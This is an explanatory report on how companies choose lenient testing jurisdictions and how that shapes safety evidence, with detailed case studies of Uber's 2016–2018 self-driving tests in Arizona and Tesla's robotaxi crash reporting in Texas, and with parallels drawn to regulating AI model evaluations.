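# Jurisdiction shopping for lax testing rules and the safety evidence of AI developers

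## How the choice of a testing place shapes safety evidence

Jurisdiction shopping is the practice of choosing where to do something, or under which legal regime, because the rules are easier to meet. Developers of risky technologies, such as self-driving cars, can do this with their safety tests. From 2018 until April 2026, a company testing self-driving cars in California had to report its miles and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. Disengagements are the occasions when the self-driving mode had to switch off, and the company had to give the reasons for them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes that rule and its replacement, a wider set of reports on system failures, stalled cars and hard braking. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation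 of autonomous vehicles* allows a driverless car onto public roads once someone has filed a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that, among other things, the car will reach a safe state if its system fails. That section does not require anyone to report failures afterwards, so the same car driven the same miles could leave very different records in the two states.

A testing venue is the place, programme or legal category in which a developer runs a test, along with its rules. A venue is lenient when it requires less permission, measurement or reporting than an available alternative. Arizona, for example, is lenient compared with California, though companies in both must follow federal crash-reporting rules. A venue can also be a programme such as a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for selected firms so that they can test a product under a regulator's supervision.

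AI models are usually tested through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These don't require a road, so a company can run them wherever it has computers. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the legal category may matter more than where it is tested. Laws often define that category by the amount of computation used in training.

### Four points where a venue changes the evidence

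Suppose a company is testing a delivery robot on city pavements. The robot and its mishaps are invented, but each has real counterparts.

The rules of the testing place determine what the company has to measure. A city that requires only a count of collisions will not learn that the robot froze forty times on pedestrian crossings. Rules can also easily leave out exposure, the amount of testing (miles, flights, patient-years, model runs) needed to turn a count of events into a rate. The Assembly's paper lists 1,352 reported crashes of self-driving vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but nobody can rank the three states' safety from those figures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that collects crash reports, states in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted its counts for fleet size or distance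 driven because companies do not have to submit either.

The testing place also determines which people and conditions a test covers. A robot tested for a year in a dry retirement suburb, for example, encounters no ice and few children. When test sites differ systematically from the places where people will use the product, the results have site selection bias, which more testing at the same sites does not reduce. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar whose work the Berkman Klein Center (2025) presents, argues that capitalism drives the major AI companies to "exploit and experiment on vulnerable populations in permissive regulatory environments." This criticism is mainly about justice, but it also matters for safety evidence, because people with little power to complain will probably leave few complaints to count.

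The robot's maker may log every fall but show investors only its three best months, with no duty to report anything to the city. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and withholding others according to what they show. Weak reporting rules make it possible, but strict places have gaps too. California's old disengagement reports covered only cars on testing permits. Once a company held a deployment permit, the duty lapsed, and the DMV learned about stalled cars from social media and the news. Information that does reach a regulator may still not reach the public. Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields of a crash report, including the narrative of what happened, as confidential business information, and the agency withholds those fields from the public if it agrees.

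Last, another authority may not be able to check or use the result. A neighbouring city receives a one-page file stating that the robot had "no serious incidents", with no definition of serious and no logs. That city is a receiving regulator, an authority that must judge a product on evidence from a test under someone else's rules. California recently put itself in the same position with its 2026 rules, which open the state to driverless trucks. A maker must first log 500,000 miles with a human driver aboard, but only 100,000 of them have to be in California. The rest can come from states that require different records or hardly any. The DMV has a partial remedy. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers must also prepare a safety case, a structured demonstration that hardware, software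 and operations are safe.

### Why a company tests where it does

While a federal bill on self-driving cars was pending in the Senate, Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations* described companies as "shopping for testbeds among the states". The phrase can cover different kinds of conduct. Some companies move to escape rules, while others move for weather, cost, speed or customers and find lighter rules when they arrive. A company can also stay where it is and arrange its work so that a lighter legal category applies.

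From outside, a company escaping rules looks much like one relocating for ordinary business reasons. After a crash in October 2021, California withdrew the permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving company, then restored it, suspended it again and restored it once more. The company has since moved its operations out of the state and now works in China. It could have left to get away from its regulator or to follow its customers. Drive.ai, another self-driving firm, was more open about choosing a state for its rules, though it passed over the laxest ones. Its chief executive told Axios that Texas was a happy medium between highly regulated states such as California and lax ones such as Arizona.

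A company's motive for choosing a testing place has little effect on the quality of its evidence. A company that tests in the desert for the sunshine lacks data on snow just as much as one that tests there to avoid a permit. Motive does matter for assigning blame and for predicting whether tighter rules would improve the testing or just move it elsewhere.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study how companies can avoid regulation without relocating. They call this "avoision", behaviour that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They find openings for it in the European Union's AI Act at three levels: a firm can place its product outside the law's scope, fit it inside an exemption, or steer it into a category with lighter duties. They cite precedents from other areas of regulation. Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck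 under American environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks than for passenger cars. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so firms have good reason to obey the letter of the law while looking for loopholes. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documentation of such behaviour under the Act when they wrote. Their taxonomy classifies the possible loopholes but does not estimate how many firms use them.

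### Does competition between regulators lower standards?

Economists and lawyers have argued for decades over whether governments that compete for business end up with weaker rules. Pessimists describe a prisoner's dilemma in which every state would prefer high standards everywhere to low standards everywhere, but each gains by undercutting its neighbours, so all end up with low standards. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separates two claims combined in this theory: that competition loosens rules, and that looser rules leave people worse off. The legal scholar Richard Revesz, as Swire reads him, thought competition could loosen rules and still serve the public, since residents may sensibly trade some strictness for jobs. That defence seems weaker for safety tests, because the residents who get the jobs are only some of the people who will later depend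 on the evidence.

Much of the data comes from American environmental law, where states enforce federal standards with varying vigor. Engel combined a survey of state regulators with studies of how companies choose locations, and concluded that a race to the bottom exists. The strongest recent support comes from Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. Over 35 years of state enforcement of surface-mining and air-pollution rules, they find that states follow laxer rivals but not stricter ones, as the theory predicts.

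David Konisky's earlier work gave less support to the idea of a race to the bottom. His study of air, water and hazardous-waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000, summarised by the political science site Good Authority, found that states reacted to one another, but without the same lopsidedness. In his doctoral thesis, some states weakened their efforts under competition and others strengthened them. These results need not conflict with those of the newer study, which covers more than twice as many years but a different mix of programmes. States may race to the bottom in mining but not in hazardous waste.

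Sceptics also doubt the first step, that firms move at all. Mary Graham, writing for Brookings in 1998, called the evidence "overwhelming" that businesses rarely choose locations by the strictness of environmental rules. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. Carruthers and Lamoreaux argue that a race requires firms to migrate in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set rules to influence that migration. They find that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". More often, politics inside each jurisdiction produces a patchwork of rules. William Magnuson, in *The Race to the Middle*, expects states to converge on middling rules, partly because corporations want familiar rules and partly because mainstream rules carry less risk of federal intervention. Drive.ai's choice of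 Texas fits that account fairly well.

These findings conflict less than their labels suggest, because Graham's evidence is about firms and Konisky and Woods's is about officials. Officials may enforce rules less strictly because they fear that firms will leave, even when those firms would have stayed.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to testing. Jurisdiction shopping requires only the first of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions, that a firm moves. No government has to lower its standards to attract it. A test programme is also much easier to move than the plants behind Graham's remark, since a lorry can carry a few cars and a model evaluation can be run remotely in another country. Tests may well move because of rules more often than factories do, but these studies measured enforcement and location, not the quality of test evidence.

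### Moves and countermoves in AI

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold apply the argument to AI using a simplified game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose between complying and evading. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, or tolerates the evasion. A company can also leave the market. The game ends in one of four ways: no regulation, compliance, a mixture in which some companies comply while others evade, or withdrawal. Companies are more likely to comply when evading costs more than complying, or when they fear that evasion will bring harsher rules later.

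Each ending affects the safety evidence, though the authors do not spell out how. If firms comply, the government gets the measurements it asked for. If some evade the rules, it gets measurements only from the others. These may be the more careful firms, in which case anyone who treats their results as typical will think the industry is safer than it is. After a withdrawal, the country gets no evidence from tests of its own.

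Lancieri and colleagues see four possible patterns when many governments regulate AI at once. Countries may keep separate regimes and tolerate some arbitrage, or harmonise their rules through treaties and mutual recognition. One large, strict market may set the standard for everybody, as when Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. Or each country may insist on full control, and companies then build separate products. The published article, *AI regulation* (2025), describes the underlying choice as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Lancieri and colleagues expect a good deal of fragmentation, and they suggest that the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several earlier AI safety measures, could encourage companies to shift operations to America.

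Jurisdiction shopping may also occur on a smaller scale within the European Union, whose AI Act provides for national sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which providers favour whichever national sandbox seems least stringent, and points to coordination among member states as a way to limit it.

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, gives the broadest version of the worry in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay from the university. Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who landed their cargo a few miles down the coast to escape a king's tax. If one country demands strict stress-testing of advanced models and another does not, avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. The essay warns about incentives but names no developer that has moved for this reason. Its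 most practical proposal is for regulators to require "governance passports", auditable records of how developers trained, tested and monitored a model, as a condition of entering their market.

### Judging a lenient venue

Whether leniency damaged the evidence in a particular case depends on what the developer did not collect, what it collected but did not disclose, and what would have happened under the stricter rules available at the time. The same questions apply to a drone, a drug or a language model. Formal models of disclosure examine when an outsider should treat nondisclosure as bad news.

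People tend not to ask what would have happened under stricter rules. Sometimes the same test would have taken place with a better record, and the lenient rules are to blame for the difference. Sometimes the record would have had the same gap. For example, a company that moved a deployed robotaxi service from Arizona to California in 2024 would still not have had to report stalled cars to the DMV. And sometimes there would have been no test. Until April 2026, California barred autonomous vehicles above about 10,000 pounds from its roads, so the maker of a driverless lorry had to go elsewhere to gather evidence from public roads.

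## Uber's self-driving tests in Arizona, 2016 to 2018

Uber, the ride-hailing company, ran self-driving cars in San Francisco for a week in December 2016 and then shipped them to Arizona. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The report draws on Uber's internal records, so readers can compare what the company knew with what each state would have required it to report.

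### A week in San Francisco

California required a permit from anyone testing autonomous vehicles on its roads. Permit holders had to report all crashes and disengagements, and the public could read the reports. Twenty companies had permits, but Uber launched its service on 14 December without one. The DMV threatened legal action within hours.

Thanawala (2016) pointed out in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, had a permit and had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010. In Pittsburgh, where Uber had been testing since September, no rule required Uber to release any information about crashes.

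California law defined autonomous vehicles as those capable of driving without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, said that its cars needed constant monitoring and so fell outside the law, much like cars with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016), Levandowski also denied that Uber was trying to avoid accident disclosures. His argument seems to exempt the companies that did have permits as well, because they were also testing with people at the wheel. California had no rules for testing without a driver aboard until 2018.

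Uber first tried to get its cars into a more lightly regulated legal category, a manoeuvre that Yew and colleagues call avoision, and changed states only when that failed. After witnesses saw its cars run red lights in San Francisco, Uber blamed human error. It even used one of the incidents to support its case, saying it showed why the cars needed constant monitoring and therefore no permit. *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017) relays a New York Times report, based on internal documents and two anonymous employees, that Uber's mapping software was at fault. The public had a false explanation for about two months, until someone leaked the actual cause.

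On 21 December the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of Uber's 16 cars because the company had not properly marked them as test vehicles. The DMV invited Uber to apply for a permit, which would have let it keep testing in California if it accepted the reporting duties. Uber declined, and the cars left for Arizona by truck the next morning.

### What Arizona required

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been courting Uber on social media. "California may not want you, but we do," he said in a statement quoted in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised the state as ideal partly because it required "no special permits or licensing" (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016).

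According to Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, Uber would not say whether the dispute in California had prompted the move. Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona. CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny* describes emails showing that the company had begun testing in Phoenix in August 2016, four months before the trucks arrived. Uber might well have expanded there anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that it sent these cars to Arizona because it had lost their registrations in California.

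The Guardian reported, based on the same emails, that Uber and the governor's office had kept the early tests out of public view. In one email, an Uber executive asked the office to send someone "discreet" to warn the Phoenix police. The governor's office called the allegation of secret testing "categorically false" and pointed to news coverage from 2016. Local station 12 News noted that the allegation was based largely on the executive's message. Arizona law did not require Uber or the governor's office to tell the public about the tests.

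Two executive orders governed the tests. The first, from August 2015, allowed companies to operate automated vehicles with or without anyone inside, as long as someone could direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. It did not tell the transportation department to require applications, though the department could have added its own rules, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*.

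The second order came on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the department a written statement within 60 days of starting. The statement had to confirm that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, that they could reach a safe state if the system failed, and that they met registration, licensing and insurance rules. The department had no process for verifying the statements. For cars with a person inside, the order only required companies to obey existing law. Uber always had an operator aboard, so it never submitted a statement or an application.

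### What Uber knew

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, and in two more a pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. In the remaining two, the Uber car struck something, once a bent bollard in a cycle lane and once a parked car, which the operator hit while swerving away from oncoming traffic. A regulator reading the full list might well have felt reassured. The NTSB gives no mileage for these counts, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. At least one crash had already been in the news, in March 2017, when an Uber car ended up on its side in Arizona and the police found Uber not at fault.

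Uber's software did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict such a crossing only if it classified the person as a pedestrian and kept tracking them as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real jaywalkers.

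Uber's fleet had driven the route of the fatal trip, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every trip was a full lap. That is a lot of driving, but it was all on the same streets, and not many people walked along the stretch where Herzberg died. A one-day count there after the crash found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. Uber could drive many miles on such a road before a jaywalker, a software error and an inattentive operator coincided.

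Uber had also made inattention more likely by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made it easier to log unusual events. Uber told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) summarises a New York Times report that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

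Uber had evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction, so the true number could have been much higher. Neither Arizona's rules nor California's crash and disengagement reports would have revealed these violations.

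### The seconds before the crash

Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was pushing a bicycle across several lanes at night, far from a crosswalk. The software classed her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane when she was walking into the car's path.

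The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency action, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Uber had designed it to brake hard only when this would prevent a collision, not just to reduce its severity.

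The operator was supposed to make up for these limits. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB concludes would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

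The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

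### How the intervention figures got out

Leaks made one measure of Uber's progress public before the crash. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reports that in March 2017 the news site Recode obtained internal documents showing that drivers had to take over once every 0.8 miles. *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (Anand) reports that in Arizona during the same period, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on a road through Scottsdale and 1.3 miles on a loop at Arizona State University. Arizona, like every other state except California, did not require companies to release such data.

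A year later, within days of Herzberg's death, The New York Times reported, based on another leak of about 100 pages, that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* compares this with Waymo's almost 5,600 miles per intervention. Waymo had reported its number to California's regulators, while Uber's appeared only in internal documents.

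That comparison probably makes Uber look worse than it was. Waymo had told California that its counts left out many thousands of routine switches out of self-driving mode, while Uber's counts could include the car handing back control near the end of a trip. The figures also came from different roads in different states. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the federal government on automation, cautioned against drawing conclusions from a single week of the 2017 data and thought Uber's drivers often intervened just to be careful. Even so, differences in counting would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than 400 times.

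California's rules might not have revealed the problem in time. Uber returned some cars to San Francisco in March 2017 and became subject to the state's reporting rules. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog later found in California's reports that Uber's cars needed human intervention at least once per mile, but the state released those reports only after the crash. The reports also covered only driving in California, so Uber's Arizona record would have stayed private.

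### Did Arizona's leniency cause the crash?

Arizona's rules explain why Uber did not have to publish its intervention rate there, but it is much harder to blame them for Herzberg's death. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, both resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight.

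At the time of the crash, Uber was also testing in San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto, and the other 2017 Volvos in its fleet ran the same software. California's permit system had apparently not kept that software off the road. For tests with a driver aboard, California required a company to train its operators, have them monitor the car, try the system in controlled conditions first, and report crashes and disengagements. Uber already had a three-week training course and a rule against phones, so it could meet most of these requirements on paper without fixing the weaknesses that led to the crash.

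A closer review of Uber's plans might have made more difference. Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber began in Pittsburgh. The state introduced guidance in July 2018, and officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Companies testing above 25 miles per hour now needed either a second operator or extra training for a single one, and had to explain how they would deal with operator inattention. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. Pennsylvania asked each for more information before approving it, and all six had two operators in the car. This is encouraging, but the Tempe crash may also have made the companies more cautious, and the NTSB acknowledges that no comprehensive study has measured whether such state rules work.

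More disclosure might not have been enough in Arizona either. The poor intervention figures had been public for a year before the crash, and Morris found that state officials had done little about these and other warning signs. No one in Arizona had the job of reviewing Uber's tests before they went ahead.

Waymo tested under the same lenient rules but disclosed far more. In October 2020 it voluntarily published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, most of them in 2019. The paper describes 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, plus 29 that, according to Waymo's simulations, would have happened if the human operator had not taken over. Together they come to about one event per 130,000 miles. The simulated contacts matter because an ordinary crash count omits software mistakes that the operator corrects in time, as Uber's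 operators presumably did on many of those 50,000 trips.

Arizona's lenient rules let developers decide whether to publish safety evidence. Waymo published detailed evidence, but it chose the period and ran the simulations itself, and a rival with worse results had no duty to publish anything comparable. People who saw only the voluntary releases could easily have formed too favourable a view of the industry.

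### The recommendation for mandatory self-assessments

NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were reports on how they handled matters such as hazard detection and crash avoidance, but did not require them. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not publish evaluations of them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the reports from anyone testing on public roads and judge whether each developer's plan had adequate safeguards, including ways to keep operators attentive. It also recommended that Arizona require applications from developers and have experts review them before granting permits.

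In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB again asked that developers be required to provide safety information and that someone be required to evaluate it. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the self-assessments remain voluntary, NHTSA still does not evaluate them, and many contain no meaningful safety or technical information. That page gives a closing date for the recommendation to Uber's self-driving division, which another developer has since bought, but none for the two recommendations to NHTSA. NHTSA now collects crash reports, which arrive only after something has gone wrong. In a self-assessment, Uber would have been asked before the crash how it planned to keep a lone operator watching the road.

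## Robotaxi testing in Texas and California, 2019 to 2026

In June 2025, Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, using self-driving cars with an employee aboard as a safety monitor. The company last logged autonomous test miles in California in 2019 and logged none from 2020 through 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Uber had moved its cars to Arizona after a public quarrel with California's regulator, while Tesla kept its California permit and did its autonomous driving elsewhere.

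### What each state requires

California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which covers commercial service. Until April 2026, companies did not have to drive a minimum distance before applying for the next permit. The California DMV now requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for cars. The California State Assembly's paper gives a figure of 10,000 miles for vehicles that stay below 25 miles per hour. Companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides.

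According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies testing autonomous vehicles must now report mileage and hard braking every month. If a driver is aboard, they also report each time the driver took over because of a system failure. If nobody is driving, they report immobilisations, which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when a person drives or retrieves the car. Each immobilisation report includes the length of the stop and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. Robotaxi companies with deployment permits report mileage and immobilisations every quarter.

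Texas created its authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles through Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, but officials could not enforce it until 28 May 2026, almost a year after Tesla's launch. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant acknowledges a written statement that its vehicles are registered and insured, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, and can obey traffic law and reach a safe state after a failure. It also certifies that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

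| | California, from April 2026 | Texas, from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before driverless service | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without | None listed |
| Safety evidence in the application | Description of a safety case | The company's written statement |
| Mileage reports | Monthly in testing, quarterly in deployment | None listed |
| Crash reports to the state | Within five days or monthly, depending on severity | None listed |
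| Reports of failures, stalls or hard braking | Monthly or quarterly, depending on the permit | None listed |
| Main ground for restricting a company | Unreasonable risk to the public | Risk of serious bodily injury or death |

The last row matters because many robotaxi failures are disruptive without hurting anyone. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) tells police that the department may act only when a vehicle's operation could cause serious bodily injury, such as permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of bodily function. A robotaxi that keeps getting stuck at intersections would probably not meet that threshold. In California, the same car would generate a report each time someone had to rescue it, and the DMV could cut the company's fleet or its hours. Texas requires a recorder whose data can be retrieved after a collision, so the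 evidence should exist, but the company has no listed duty to send it to the state.

California's mileage steps are a weak test of crash risk. Journalists estimated that Tesla's Austin fleet crashed once every 57,000 miles on average in early 2026. At that rate, a car would average 0.88 crashes over 50,000 miles and have a 42% chance of having none. Deaths and serious injuries are much rarer, so the steps provide almost no evidence about them. The steps probably do more good by making a company file months of reports before it removes the driver.

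### Why Tesla had no California miles

Tesla has logged 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016. Waymo logged more than 13 million and received seven regulatory approvals between 2014 and 2023. Tesla held only the entry-level permit, which allows testing with a driver, and a DMV spokesperson told Reuters that it had not applied for any other. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that California's approval process was long and that Tesla did not fully control the outcome. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that "regulators are ready, and they are not."

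Tesla's software was in use on California roads even though the company logged zero test miles there. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the annual reports leave out driving on private roads, in simulations and in other states, as well as driving with any system below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. The Full Self-Driving software that Tesla sells to customers is a Level 2 system, which steers and brakes but needs a driver's constant attention. In July 2025 Tesla also began what it called a robotaxi service around San Francisco, in which human drivers carried passengers while using this software, and the reports left out those miles too.

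Anthony Levandowski made much the same claim about Uber's cars in 2016. Tesla's claim looks stronger because the company tells its customers that a human is driving. The California DMV has since given itself broader grounds to challenge such claims. Under the definitions in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it can consider a company's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage when deciding whether a vehicle is autonomous.

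Tesla's written comments on the new rules suggest that the rules influenced where it tested. The company questioned the need for testing on California roads and for minimum mileages, and complained of "overly burdensome reporting requirements". But Tesla also had an ordinary reason to start in Austin, where it has its headquarters, and Musk attributes its slow expansion into new cities to caution.

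### The federal crash-reporting order

Federal rules applied in Austin alongside Texas's. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes on public roads in every state, for the companies it names. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, the month of Tesla's launch. It applies when automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

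A company has five days to report a crash if it killed someone or sent someone to hospital, if a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, or if an airbag deployed. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report only crashes in which their car hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

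The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. NHTSA designed these limits to filter out many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary self-driving car. The amendment also ended one-day reports, as well as monthly filings by companies with nothing to report. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the paperwork now takes companies an estimated 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Collecting less data to reduce paperwork seems reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it makes trends harder to interpret, because the new threshold alone could cause a fall in reported crashes after June 2025.

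When NHTSA invited comments on its crash-reporting order in 2026, commenters asked it to collect more data. It declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses, or to have their reports independently checked. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage during an investigation if a crash looks suspicious.

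The early warning does work in Texas. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Each car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for stopped ones. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles.

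### Tesla's redacted crash reports

A company can claim the narrative of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for as confidential business information. To hide a narrative, the company ticks a box, puts brackets around the confidential words and sends NHTSA's lawyers a request with its reasons. NHTSA then withholds the bracketed text until its chief counsel rules on the request, so a company that files properly gets secrecy immediately, even if the request is later denied.

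NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality requests narrow. For almost a year, Tesla redacted the entire narrative of every robotaxi crash, while Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published theirs. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to assess its progress and that publishing them would harm it financially. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets companies remove details that help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened.

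Tesla could have used the label in any state, but it had a greater effect in Texas. NHTSA says the law forbids it to share information labeled this way even with state governments, and the Texas Department of Transportation was among those that raised the publication of the data with the agency. Texas had no crash reports of its own, so unless police attended a crash, the state could know little more about it than the public did. California required companies with testing permits to report crashes to the state as well, so it would have had a second record.

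In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its crash reports with the narratives visible. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reproduced all of them in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. The 17 crashes took place in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. In eight, another road user hit the Tesla, which was stationary in six of those cases. In eight others, the Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle, including a metal chain, an electrical pole and a tow truck. The remaining crash involved a dog that ran into the road and later ran away. The most serious injury was to a safety monitor, who sought medical evaluation after an SUV hit the car from behind.

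Electrek concludes that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. That is fair, but it depends on excluding two crashes in which a remote employee was driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help when the car would not move forward. A remote operator took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 an operator drove another car into a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote workers at other companies typically advise the driving software rather than drive the cars. From a passenger's point of view, the remote staff are part of the service. In about half of all the crashes, the Tesla hit something.

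The redactions had made some crashes look worse than they were and others look better. For one crash in December 2025, the public record described a collision with a fixed object at 17 miles per hour while the car was driving straight. But uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, and the flat tyre touched a kerb as the car slowed to pull over. The record of the fence crash gave readers no reason to suspect that a remote employee had been driving. Many of the crashes had causes other than Tesla's software, so the company's secrecy was not proof that the software was to blame.

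Tesla has continued to publish crash narratives. One from September 2026, in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a car in Dallas driving over a pothole, after which a passenger reportedly sought medical care. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers a third crash under remote control, into a tree stump in May. Crash reports leave out remote interventions that ended safely, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how risky interventions are. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often interventions end in a crash.

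Tesla also writes the narratives itself. In one report from June 2026, it wrote that its car came to a stop before an SUV reversed into it, but another field in the same report lists the Tesla as backing up.

### One crash per 57,000 miles

In February 2026, when the narratives were still hidden, Electrek estimated that the fleet had crashed once every 57,000 paid miles, based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). That was nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers crash.

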